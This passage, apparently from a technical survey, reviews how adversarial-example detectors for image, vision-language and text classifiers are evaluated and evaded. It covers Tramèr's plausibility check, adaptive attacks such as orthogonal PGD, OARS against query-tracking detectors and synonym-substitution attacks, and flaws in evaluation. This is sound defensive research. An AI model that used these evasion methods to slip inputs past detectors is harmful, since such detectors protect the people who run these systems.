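| Jha | ImageNet | 2/255 (L∞) | 30% | 55% |

Only Roth and Jha claimed less robustness for their detectors than the best classifiers already achieved. Tramèr describes the other 12 claims as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, which is accurate for most but overstates a few. Grosse's claim exceeds the best classifier by only four points, and the claim for one ImageNet detector missing from the table was 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. Ordinary progress could close gaps of that size.

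Several of the 12 had already failed in practice. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detectors of Grosse, Feinman, and Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017. The check can show that a claim is suspiciously strong, but a modest claim can pass and still be wrong. Roth's detector passes comfortably, yet the adaptive attack of 2020 evaded it every time.

Later researchers have applied the check to their own work. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) reported 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a system that can reject inputs and also retrains on the unlabelled test images before labelling them. They were reassured that this was below a "theoretical upper bound" of 79%. The 79% is only what the best classifier of 2021 achieved at 4/255, so the bound rises whenever someone trains a better one.

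### A budget that forces chance

The MNIST claim by Raghuram and colleagues fails for a reason that doesn't depend on the theorem. They reported that their detector missed at most 5% of adversarial images from an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 8.9, while flagging at most 20% of ordinary images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget can change every pixel by about 81 of the 255 brightness steps. It is more than four times the average distance Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an unprotected MNIST classifier.

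Tramèr points out that the budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker given a picture of a 4 can therefore usually replace it with a genuine picture of a 9 and stay within the budget. The classifier correctly labels the new picture a 9, but the test counts this as an error because the original was a 4. The detector flags these genuine pictures about as often as any others, so its detection rate roughly equals its false positive rate.

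This attack needs only a collection of digits to choose from, not gradients or knowledge of the detector. The adaptive attack that Raghuram and colleagues used was therefore much weaker than the best one available. No detector could have passed a rigorous test with this budget, so a good score is stronger evidence of a weak attack than of a good detector.

### Has the comparison shifted?

Classifiers have improved since the survey. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them mainly by accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with 66.10% for the best 2021 model trained without extra real images. The record dates from 2024 and still stood in mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same model first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. One entry appeared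 to beat the record with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack better suited to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

Despite these gains, the most ambitious detection claims still imply higher accuracy than classifiers have achieved. Lee's detector implies 81% accuracy at 10/255 and Li's implies 80% at 13/255. Both exceed the best accuracy at 8/255, although a larger budget can only make classification harder. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the leaderboard's best accuracy even on unaltered images, 95.23%.

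It is less clear whether the weaker claims still exceed the best classifiers. Feinman's detector implied a robust accuracy of 43% at an L2 distance of 1.35, only seven points above the best classifier in 2021, and a newer classifier may have closed the gap. The leaderboard doesn't directly update this comparison or the one for Miller's claim, because its L2 tests use a budget of 0.5. The gap for Miller's claim was much larger, at 45 points.

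The record also seems to have a limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who set it, trained many classifiers of different sizes for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% at 8/255. Three members of the team then tried to label the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best classifier. Human accuracy on the full set would also average about 90%, assuming people would label all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they now looked like something else or didn't clearly show anything.

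A detector with 95% robust accuracy at 16/255 would thus imply a classifier that is more accurate at 8/255 than these three people. The comparison is rough because the study was small and the attack targeted a network. People might do worse against images designed to fool them.

### Certified detectors

Weak attacks cannot inflate the score of a certified defence. For each input it accepts as certified, such a defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget leads to an undetected wrong label. If detecting were much easier than Tramèr's theorem suggests, certified detectors should be far ahead of certified classifiers at half the distance. Tramèr compared a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10:

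| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures agree to within two points. When scores are proved, rejection appears to do little more than double the distance a system can withstand. This supports the view that the excess in the other comparisons came from weak attacks.

It is still a comparison of one detector with one classifier, and Tramèr gives it limited weight. A slow method could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so a slow classifier with a record certified score would not be surprising. The theorem therefore rules out less for certified defences than for uncertified ones.

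Certification also gives a practical version of the converse. The system accepts an input only if it can prove that the classifier's label is the same everywhere within ε/2. When the original image is robustly classified, a mislabelled version within ε cannot pass this test, because the midpoint between the two images has the correct label. But the proof sometimes fails for safe inputs, and the system then rejects them.

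### Does a slow classifier count?

The most obvious objection is that nobody could run the classifier in the theorem. At a search distance of 4/255, there are up to nine options for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, so checking every combination would mean running the detector on up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The classifiers in the comparison are all fast, and perhaps slow ones that researchers have not built could be much more robust.

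Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does not do as well on new ones. The classifier in the theorem needs no more training data than the detector it is built from, so its robustness would be surprising however long it took to run. Tramèr concedes that this evidence is not proof.

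Bartoldson and colleagues set their record with 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. RobustBench does not count synthetic images of this kind as extra data, so computation during training has in effect produced some robustness. The classifier in the theorem, however, does its extra work only when it receives an input. Francesco Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra computation on each image and found that none improved on fixed classifiers.

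Extra computation on each input can help in principle. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks in which a defender who computes after seeing the input provably beats every defender who publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on tasks with many valid answers to each question. It gives no reason to expect the same for labelling photographs, so Tramèr's answer still seems sound for the detectors he surveyed.

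The converse is much easier to make practical. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, replaced the full search with ten gradient steps. If those steps find a differently labelled image within about 1.4/255, the system rejects the input. Under a collection of adaptive attacks at 8/255, the system had a robust accuracy with detection of about 57% on CIFAR-10, which passes Tramèr's check easily. The claim for Raghuram's surveyed detector was almost the same accuracy, 56%, but for an L2 budget of 4.0. That budget allows far more changes, including every change within 8/255 per colour value, since none of those exceeds an L2 distance of about 1.7.

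### Attacks without a distance

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, so it needs a true distance. The size of an adversarial patch, a conspicuous sticker placed somewhere in a picture, is not a true distance. If one patch covers a small square in the top left corner and another covers a small square in the bottom right, the smallest single patch that could produce both changes covers nearly the whole picture. Two changes of size ε/2 can therefore combine into one much larger than ε, so the proof does not apply to patches. Tramèr lists this as an open problem.

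The theorem also assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and changes it slightly. Gluch and colleagues note that it does not apply to their setting, where attackers may submit any input and the defender only has to flag the attackers' inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones.

### What the authors had claimed

Many of the surveyed papers tested only fixed attacks, and their authors could object that they never promised more. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of the worst case because the papers go on to conclude that their detectors are robust in general, and for those papers the criticism is fair. A paper that claims only to catch the fast gradient sign method at a given budget does not contradict the theorem, because the search in the construction may find an accepted image with a wrong label that this attack would never have produced. The survey shows that the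 scores can't be read as worst-case figures, but the measurements themselves may be accurate. Raghuram and colleagues can less easily object that they promised only results on fixed attacks, since they presented their figures as results against adaptive attacks.

Chen and colleagues object to the measure itself. Robust risk with detection never counts the rejection of an altered image as an error, however small the change. Such rejections can be a problem, for example when a self-driving car refuses to read a speed-limit sign because of a speck of dirt. They tested a system called CCAT on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, and found a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, CCAT rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

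One proposal is to count rejection as an error for small changes and allow it only for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, CCAT fails on 72% of images when rejecting an altered image never counts as an error, and on all of them when it counts as an error for changes of up to a twentieth of that limit. The system introduced with the proposal fails on 43% under both rules.

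## Image detectors trained or designed to resist adaptive attackers

Designers who expect attackers to adapt can attack their own detector throughout training and teach it to recognise the results. Metzen and colleagues did this in 2017 with changes of at most one brightness step. Later designers have allowed much larger changes, with some success. In the most informative of the recent tests, the detector catches a little under half of the attacks aimed at it. Several other detectors score much higher, but the attacks used to test them show signs of having failed.

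### Training as a game against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters φ until its average error on the training images is small. Adversarial training tries to make the average worst-case error small:

min over φ of the average, over images x, of [ max over δ within the budget of error(x + δ; φ) ]

Training is a minimax game in which the attacker picks the change δ that maximizes the error, and the defender picks φ to minimize that maximum.

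*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) introduces RADAR, a method for training a detector against an attacker that adapts to it. The attacker tries to increase both the classifier's error and the detector's. Training updates only the detector. In each round, RADAR attacks a batch of images with the orthogonal method of Bryniarski and colleagues, mixes the altered images with the originals and adjusts the detector to separate them. The next round's attack targets the updated detector.

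Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the program uses the worst change that its search finds, and the true maximum may be higher. A low error after training can therefore mean either that no effective change exists within the budget or that one exists and the search no longer finds it.

Lapid and colleagues tried six network designs on CIFAR-10, on the house-number photographs of SVHN and on 50 classes of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. They first trained the detectors on plain PGD images and then continued with RADAR. These are averages over the six designs, with attack success measured at a 5% false positive rate:

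| Dataset | Training | AUROC, plain PGD | AUROC, orthogonal attack | Success of orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | plain PGD | 1.00 | 0.13 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | RADAR | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| SVHN | plain PGD | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98% |
| SVHN | RADAR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0% |
| ImageNet | plain PGD | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98% |
| ImageNet | RADAR | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0% |

In the plain-PGD rows, the same detectors have a perfect AUROC in the lenient test and an AUROC near 0 in the rigorous one. The results in the RADAR rows are less credible.

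The attacks succeeded less often when they had a larger budget for changing the image. At a 5% false positive rate, the protected system withstood 99.2% of orthogonal attacks with a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). For some detectors, attack success rose as high as 17% as the budget shrank. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the attacks with the larger budget must have missed adversarial images that the attacks with the smaller budget found.

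The plain attack also beat the adaptive one in some tests. On ImageNet, the RADAR-trained ResNet-18 detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against the adaptive orthogonal attack but 0.95 against plain PGD. A competent adaptive attack should never do worse than one that ignores the detector.

The search may have been too coarse. Lapid and colleagues used a step size of 0.03, almost half the budget of 16/255, which makes it hard to settle in a small region that meets both aims. If they kept that step size for the budget of 0.01, a single step exceeded the budget. They also found that after RADAR training the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value within a few steps, and took this as a sign of robustness. A stuck search would produce the same plateau, and the binarization test could have helped to distinguish it from robustness.

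Tramèr's plausibility check also casts doubt on RADAR's reported results. For the VGG-13 design on CIFAR-10, the reported error rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 89% at 16/255. If those rates are right, then by Tramèr's theorem a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255 must exist, but the record is 73.71%. RADAR may well make detectors harder to evade, but we can't tell from these tests by how much.

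### A second classifier that checks the first

*Learning to Verify* describes a detector with similar training and a much more modest result. Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far leave the original classifier alone and train a copy of it, which they call the verifier. The verifier sees the same image as the classifier and computes its own probability for every class. The suspicion score is

A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

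If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a separate threshold for each label. They set aside 15% of the training images, group them by the label the classifier gives them, and make each group's threshold the score that 95% of its images fall below. On new ordinary images, these thresholds produced false positive rates between 5.1% and 5.6%.

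To train the verifier, the program picks a wrong label for each image and searches within 8/255 for an altered version. This version should make the classifier give the wrong label, make the verifier fail to give the right one, and produce internal signals in the classifier that resemble those of a genuine member of the wrong class. To measure that resemblance, the program records an "activation signature" for each class, the typical values of up to 256 signals that best separate its genuine members from impostors. The verifier then learns to give the altered image its original label. The system does not need the signatures at run time.

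The verifier is therefore an adversarially trained classifier, and the detector flags images on which the verifier assigns too low a probability to the ordinary classifier's answer. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and here the verifier was right on 85.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. So on at least 7.7% of these images, the classifier was right and the verifier ranked a different label first. The detector flagged only 5.6%, so it must have accepted some images on which the two disagreed. An attacker can exploit this, because the verifier only has to assign enough probability to the classifier's wrong label, even if it ranks another label higher.

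### How many attacks get through

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and the verifier together, using 80 search steps instead of the seven used in training. For each test they kept 1,000 altered images that had received the intended wrong label, and counted how many of them the detector accepted. They call this share the bypass rate:

| Dataset | Attack | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Bypass |
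|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.79 | 22% | 57% |
| SVHN | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.81 | 25% | 57% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.80 | 29% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 0.65 | 1% | 96% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 0.72 | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 0.88 | 47% | 38% |

More than half of the PGD attacks still get through, but that is far fewer than the roughly 95% that would get past a detector guessing at random. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, let through at least 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.03 or less.

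The adaptive training accounts for nearly all of this. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left it out in a CIFAR-10 experiment, the AUROC under PGD fell from 81.66% to 0.98% and bypass rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. (The starting figures differ a little from those in the table, which are averages over three training runs.) Without adaptive training, the verifier is close to a second copy of the classifier, so when one assigns an image to a class with high confidence, the other usually assigns it to the same class.

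The signatures, which gave the method its name, did not help detection. A version trained without them had an AUROC of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and a bypass rate of 51%, both better than the full system's. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on ordinary images.

Much of the difference in the L2 results may come from the size of the budget, though Vashagh and Razavi-Far present it as a limitation in generalising to a different kind of change. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the L2 limit of 3.0 allows every change that keeps each colour value within 8/255 of the original, and many larger ones. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels square, with nine times as many colour values. If the test used them at that size, as the longer processing times suggest, 3.0 is equivalent to less than five brightness steps per value. That would explain why the L2 attack is easier to catch than PGD on STL-10 but harder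 on the other two datasets.

The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 is another example of how AUROC can mislead. The detector's AUROC of 0.65 was above chance, but at a threshold set for 5% false positives it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

Two other search methods, neither used in training, gave bypass rates on CIFAR-10 within half a percentage point of the L∞ PGD attack's, which suggests that more searching of the same kind would gain little. But all three methods optimized for the same two goals, and the 2017 dropout detector showed how much a better objective can strengthen an attack. Each attack also had to produce one particular wrong label. An attacker who would accept any of the nine wrong labels can try them all and submit whichever image passes, so the real bypass rate is probably higher than 57%.

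The claim is at least plausible. The reported errors imply a robust accuracy with detection of about 30% at 8/255, which easily passes Tramèr's check. The record classifier has much higher robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit without a detector, though it was trained on far more data.

### Unseen attacks and adaptive attacks

Whether an attack is adaptive is a separate question from whether it is unseen, meaning absent from the detector's training. The PGD attack on the verifier was adaptive, although the verifier had trained on PGD. If someone submits a rotated image without knowing that a detector trained on PGD is in place, the attack is unseen but not adaptive.

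A good score on unseen attacks suggests that the detector has learned something several attack methods have in common. It is weak evidence about whether an attacker who knows what the detector measures can avoid producing that signal. Three other image detectors from 2026 show the difference between detecting unseen attacks and resisting informed attackers, partly because their designers tested such different things.

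In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They score each image against 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. They then compute 43 numbers from the scores, which describe, for example, whether related phrases match about equally well and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

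On CIFAR-10, AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 when the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. A detector trained only on PGD scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on four unseen attacks. AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.82 under attacks that took the detector into account.

The paper does not give the objective of these detector-aware attacks or explain how they balanced their two aims. The results for the rival detectors suggest that the attacks were weak. Four simple methods, including kernel density and LID, kept AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74 in the same test. One of the four uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a signal is from typical signals, scaled by their usual spread. It scored between 0.64 and 0.74, yet a simplified version scored below 0.01 on CIFAR-10 when the same two researchers attacked it in *Learning to Verify*. The two versions used signals from different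 networks, but neither had adaptive training, and a smooth distance is easy for an attacker to reduce. The figures of 0.77 to 0.82 are therefore best read as upper estimates.

A detector that reads a classifier's internal signals stops working when the operator replaces the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tried to transfer such a detector to a new classifier. Reusing it unchanged gave an average AUROC of 0.30. They then kept the detector's core and trained an adapter to convert the new classifier's signals into the form the core expects. The adapter was trained using the old classifier's signals for the same image as a reference. This raised the average to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. When only 1% of the training data was available, training from scratch worked better than using the adapter.

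All of these scores come from detector-aware attacks, and the paper reports none for attacks that ignore the detector. The ranking of the attacks is odd, because a longer search should help the attacker. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.836, and an attack with 100 steps was the easiest, at 0.912.

The attack's objective probably explains this. It adds the classification error to a term for evading the detector, with equal weights throughout, so a long search can keep making the wrong label more certain instead of evading the detector, a problem Bryniarski and colleagues described. *USAD* (2026), which compares a set of images statistically with known ordinary ones, uses a similar unweighted sum in its own adaptive test.

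Another reason to doubt the AUROC of 0.877 is that the detector was trained only on attacks against the classifier. After such training, the detectors of Lapid and colleagues mostly scored close to 0 under adaptive attack, and so did the verifier without its adaptive training.

The third detector, SAEgis, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal signals from a small selection of features, here 64 at a time out of 32,768. SAEgis trains its autoencoder without adversarial images, then uses 100 attacked images to find the 256 features that respond most to attacks. It flags an image if unusually many of those features are active, with a threshold meant to flag 2% of ordinary images.

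A version of the detector that combines three layers of the model caught 91% to 100% of adversarial images from the attack used to choose the features, and 90% to 99% from two newer attacks. A version that reads only the layer between the vision and language parts caught just 28% to 58% from the newer attacks. The designers suggest that attacks differ in their broad effects but leave similar traces in fine texture, which the earliest layer picks up.

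The evaluation included no attacks designed to evade the detector. The false positive rate also depended on the source of the images. In one test, the single-layer version's features and threshold were chosen using everyday photographs, and the detector was then applied to medical images. Its reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the clean medical images.

| Detector | Same attack | Unseen attack | Detector-aware attack |
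|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles, CIFAR-10 | AUROC 0.98–1.00 | AUROC 0.90–0.98 | AUROC 0.77–0.82 |
| GraphRectify, average of three datasets | not reported | not reported | AUROC 0.84–0.91 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 91–100% detected | 90–99% detected | not tested |

The last column can't be used to rank the detectors, because they were tested against attacks of different strengths. GraphRectify looks better than the verifier in that column, but the verifier's AUROC of about 0.8 comes from a more convincing attack.

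### Watching the sequence of queries

Attackers who can't read a model's parameters often send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and use the answers to decide how to change the picture next. A service can look for these similar queries instead of judging each image separately. Blacklight, a well-known detector of this type, rounds pixel values coarsely, cuts each image into short strips and checks how many strips match those from earlier queries.

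Harmless users also send similar images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) ran Blacklight with its CIFAR-10 settings on 100 attack sequences and 100 harmless sequences of frames from a fixed camera, and it flagged all 200.

Their own detector adds a second check. It first finds groups of similar queries, rounding pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight and partly at random to make the comparison harder to evade. It then looks at the classifier's probability for the label of the first image in the group. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. For camera frames it should vary without a pattern. The detector measures this with the Ljung–Box test, whose standard formula is

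Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between each probability and the one k queries before it. The detector flags the group if a Q this large would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time. It caught all 100 attack sequences and flagged none of 300 harmless ones, but none of those attacks took the new detector into account.

Lee and colleagues ran an adaptive test with OARS, an attack that first probes the detector to learn how different two queries must be to count as unrelated, then spaces its queries at least that far apart. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), the paper that introduced OARS, reported that at least one version of the attack had a 99% success rate against each of four such detectors, including Blacklight. Lee and colleagues ran two versions against the similarity check, using 20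 images from each of two datasets and allowing up to 50,000 queries per image, and neither version succeeded on any image.

Lee and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack can get past their similarity check only by adding so much noise that it defeats its own purpose. Their measurements weakly support this. Against the version without random rounding, one form of OARS settled on noise of up to about 15 brightness steps in either direction on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.5 against Blacklight. The typical size of the 15-step noise is between eight and nine steps, about the same as the 8/255 that many tests allow in a finished adversarial image. Random rounding probably raises the amount needed, but OARS's estimate of that amount was too low.

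The queries also contain the noise, and only the final image has to look benign. A better argument would be that the attacker learns too little from noisy queries to make progress, which may be why the attacks failed.

The test was probably too easy. Against Blacklight, a detector that OARS had beaten in 2023, the same two versions of OARS failed on every CIFAR-10 image and succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. If an attack can't break a detector already known to be weak, its failure against a new one is poor evidence that the new one is robust. Even if the test was hard enough, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

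The noise argument also addresses only one of the detector's two checks. The detector raises an alarm only if the queries are similar and their probabilities follow a pattern, so an attacker needs to defeat just one check. An attacker could keep the queries as similar as before but break the pattern by shuffling their order, where the attack allows it, or by mixing in copies of the original picture. Lee and colleagues tested OARS against the similarity check alone. A transfer attack avoids both checks because the attacker searches on a substitute model and sends the real one a single image.

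## Text-attack detectors and the choice of which inputs to score

Attacks on text classifiers usually replace whole words with synonyms. They require the new text to stay close in meaning to the old one, rather than within a perturbation budget of the kind used for images. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) gives an example from a news classifier. An attack changed the headline "Tabbed Browsing Flaws Detected" to "Tabbed searches mistakes Detected" and made similar changes in the story below it, such as replacing "features" with "hallmarks". The classifier labelled the original as science and technology with 99.0% confidence and the altered version as world news with 54.2% confidence.

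The attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to find which matter most for the correct label. It then tries synonyms for those words, starting with the most important, and stops as soon as the label changes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports that TextFooler used an average of 334 queries per news story against a classifier built on the language model BERT.

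Many detectors look for rare words, because writers tend to choose common words and an attacker who replaces them with synonyms often has to use rarer ones. FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), by Maximilian Mozes and colleagues, replaces rare words with their most frequent synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original label drops too far. In the example, it changed "hallmarks" back to "features" and replaced one other word, which restored the correct label.

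Other detectors look for influential words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, explain why with the chain rule. Let F be the classifier's confidence in its label, w the list of numbers that represents a word, and L the loss that the attack minimises. A gradient attack changes w in proportion to

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂F) · (∂F/∂w)

The first factor is the same for every word, so the attack makes its largest changes to words with high saliency, ∂F/∂w. Their detector looks for unusual patterns of saliency. WDR (word-level differential reaction), by Edoardo Mosca and colleagues, deletes each word and records how the classifier's scores change.

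Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, object that the attacker ranks words by their influence on the original label, while the detector has access only to the new label. In a clean text, the influential words also carry its meaning, so masking several of them can cause a false alarm. Their own detector uses ELECTRA, a network trained to spot words that another network has swapped in, to find the five words that seem most out of place. It then masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes.

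### Where the clean texts come from

Scoring a detector requires both attacked and clean texts. Yoo and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely discussed how to choose these texts, and described two common methods.

In Scenario 1, the tester draws two separate samples of texts. The tester attacks the correctly classified texts in one sample and keeps the successful attacks, while the other sample serves as the clean group. In Scenario 2, the tester uses one sample for both purposes. The clean group then contains the original of every successful attack, as well as the texts on which the attack failed and those the classifier had already misclassified.

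Scenario 1 lets the tester choose the ratio of attacked to clean texts, which Yoo and colleagues set at about one to one. In Scenario 2, the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds, but the attacked and clean groups share many of the same texts, which reduces chance differences in topic and length.

Yoo and colleagues tested their own detector, RDE (robust density estimation), both ways. Like kernel density for images, RDE measures how typical an input's internal signals are of training examples with the same label. These results are for news stories from a dataset called AG's News, with BERT as the classifier. PWWS and BAE are two other word-substitution attacks, and TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes in meaning:

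| Attack | Attack success | AUROC, Scenario 1 | AUROC, Scenario 2 | F1, Scenario 1 | F1, Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 93% | 92% |
| PWWS | 57% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 89% | 86% |
| BAE | 14% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 94% | 70% |
| TF-adjusted | 5% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 95% | 47% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are attacks. AUROC hardly changes because in both scenarios the clean texts are a random sample of the same test set and the attacked texts come from the same process. F1 falls because precision depends on the ratio of clean to attacked texts. The threshold allowed 10% false positives throughout. With TF-adjusted, Scenario 2 has about 21 clean texts for every attacked one, so the detector raises about two false alarms for each attack it catches.

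Neither ratio indicates how common attacks are on a real service. F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if the papers used similar ratios.

The scenarios also share a selection effect. TF-adjusted fooled the classifier on only 5% of the stories it attacked, and many of those were probably borderline cases before the attack. The clean group includes every kind of story. A detector could therefore get part of its score by recognising stories that are easy to misclassify, altered or not. A tester could rule this out by comparing the successful attacks only with their own originals.

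Both scenarios discard failed attacks. Yoo and colleagues also tried keeping them, since an attacker who cannot test attempts on the real classifier will submit some that fail. Failed attacks can still harm, for example, a company that uses reviews to learn what genuine customers think. With failed attacks included, AUROC fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, the attacks that fail most often.

Failed attacks are harder to detect because the classifier may respond to them much as it does to the originals, and some are almost identical to clean texts. Counting them lowered detection scores here, although it can inflate an image detector's score.

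### Attacks that stop too early

Standard text attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the classifier is usually unsure about the resulting text. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that the detector RDE mostly caught these uncertain cases and often missed texts the classifier confidently mislabelled.

They therefore let the attacks continue until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9 on most datasets. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, RDE's detection rate against TextFooler fell from 63% to 32% at a 10% false positive rate. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.82.

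Yin and colleagues are too harsh when they call such results worse than random guessing on the grounds that F1 dropped below 50%. On an equal mix of adversarial and normal texts, a program that flags 10% of texts at random has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 10%, so its F1 is about 17%. RDE still had an F1 of 45%.

Their own detector, ADDMU, combines two signals, which are how much the classifier's output varies when dropout is left on and how much its confidence falls when random words are masked. In the same test, ADDMU's detection rate fell only from 67% to 62%. But the longer attack was not designed to keep either signal low, and ADDMU's designers did not try an equivalent of the attack that had beaten the dropout detector for images.

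Yin and colleagues also checked whether attacked reviews kept their meaning by asking crowd workers to label the sentiment of reviews altered by two attacks. Among the BAE attacks on SST-2 that ADDMU missed, 60% had reversed the sentiment, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one example, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen", and the classifier was right to change its answer. A detector that lets such a sentence through has made no mistake, but the test counts it as a miss. Detection rates for BAE on this dataset may therefore understate how well detectors handle real adversarial examples.

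### When the attacker knows about the detector

Wang and colleagues proposed a detector called RS&V (randomized substitution and vote). It makes 25 copies of a text and replaces about 60% of the words in each, chosen at random, with synonyms. The classifier scores every copy, and the detector adds up the scores to choose a label. If this label differs from the original text's label, the detector flags the text and returns the new label. A successful attack depends on a particular combination of words, which random substitutions tend to break up.

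They first tested against an attacker unaware of the detector, which they said was the only case that earlier work on text detectors had considered. They then ran what they called a more rigorous test, in which the attacker could query the classifier and detector together. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 AG's News stories that ended up with the correct label, after any correction by the detector. It is therefore not a detection rate. The classifier is a small convolutional network, and GA, PSO and HLA are three further attacks:

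| Attack | No detector | FGWS, unaware | FGWS, aware | RS&V, unaware | RS&V, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

FGWS lost between 27 and 34 points when the attacker could query it, and in most rows it did only slightly better than no detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker avoided rare words, because FGWS has nothing to replace in a text made of common words.

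RS&V lost at most four points, and its accuracy against HLA rose slightly, though chance could explain the rise. Accuracy was 91.3% with no attack, so most of the aware attacks had very little effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the random substitutions, which keep changing the answers the attacker gets and make good replacements hard to find. This may be a real obstacle for an attacker with limited queries, or the search may have got stuck, as the first attack on the dropout detector did. The detector's designers ran the test themselves, using attacks meant for fixed classifiers. The result for FGWS is firmer because the attacks on it succeeded.

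Thai Le, Noseong Park and Dongwon Lee applied the honeypot idea to text in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020). Their detector plants trapdoors in the classifier to catch universal triggers, short phrases that cause errors when added to almost any text. An adaptive attacker reduced the detection rate to nearly zero when there was one trapdoor per label. With fifteen per label, the detector was fully robust even against a stronger attacker who trained a copy of the detection network and avoided the most likely trapdoor words. Extra trapdoors had helped the image version of Honeypot only a little. Triggers are built from whole words, so an attacker has fewer ways around the trapdoors than one who can make small changes to thousands of pixels.

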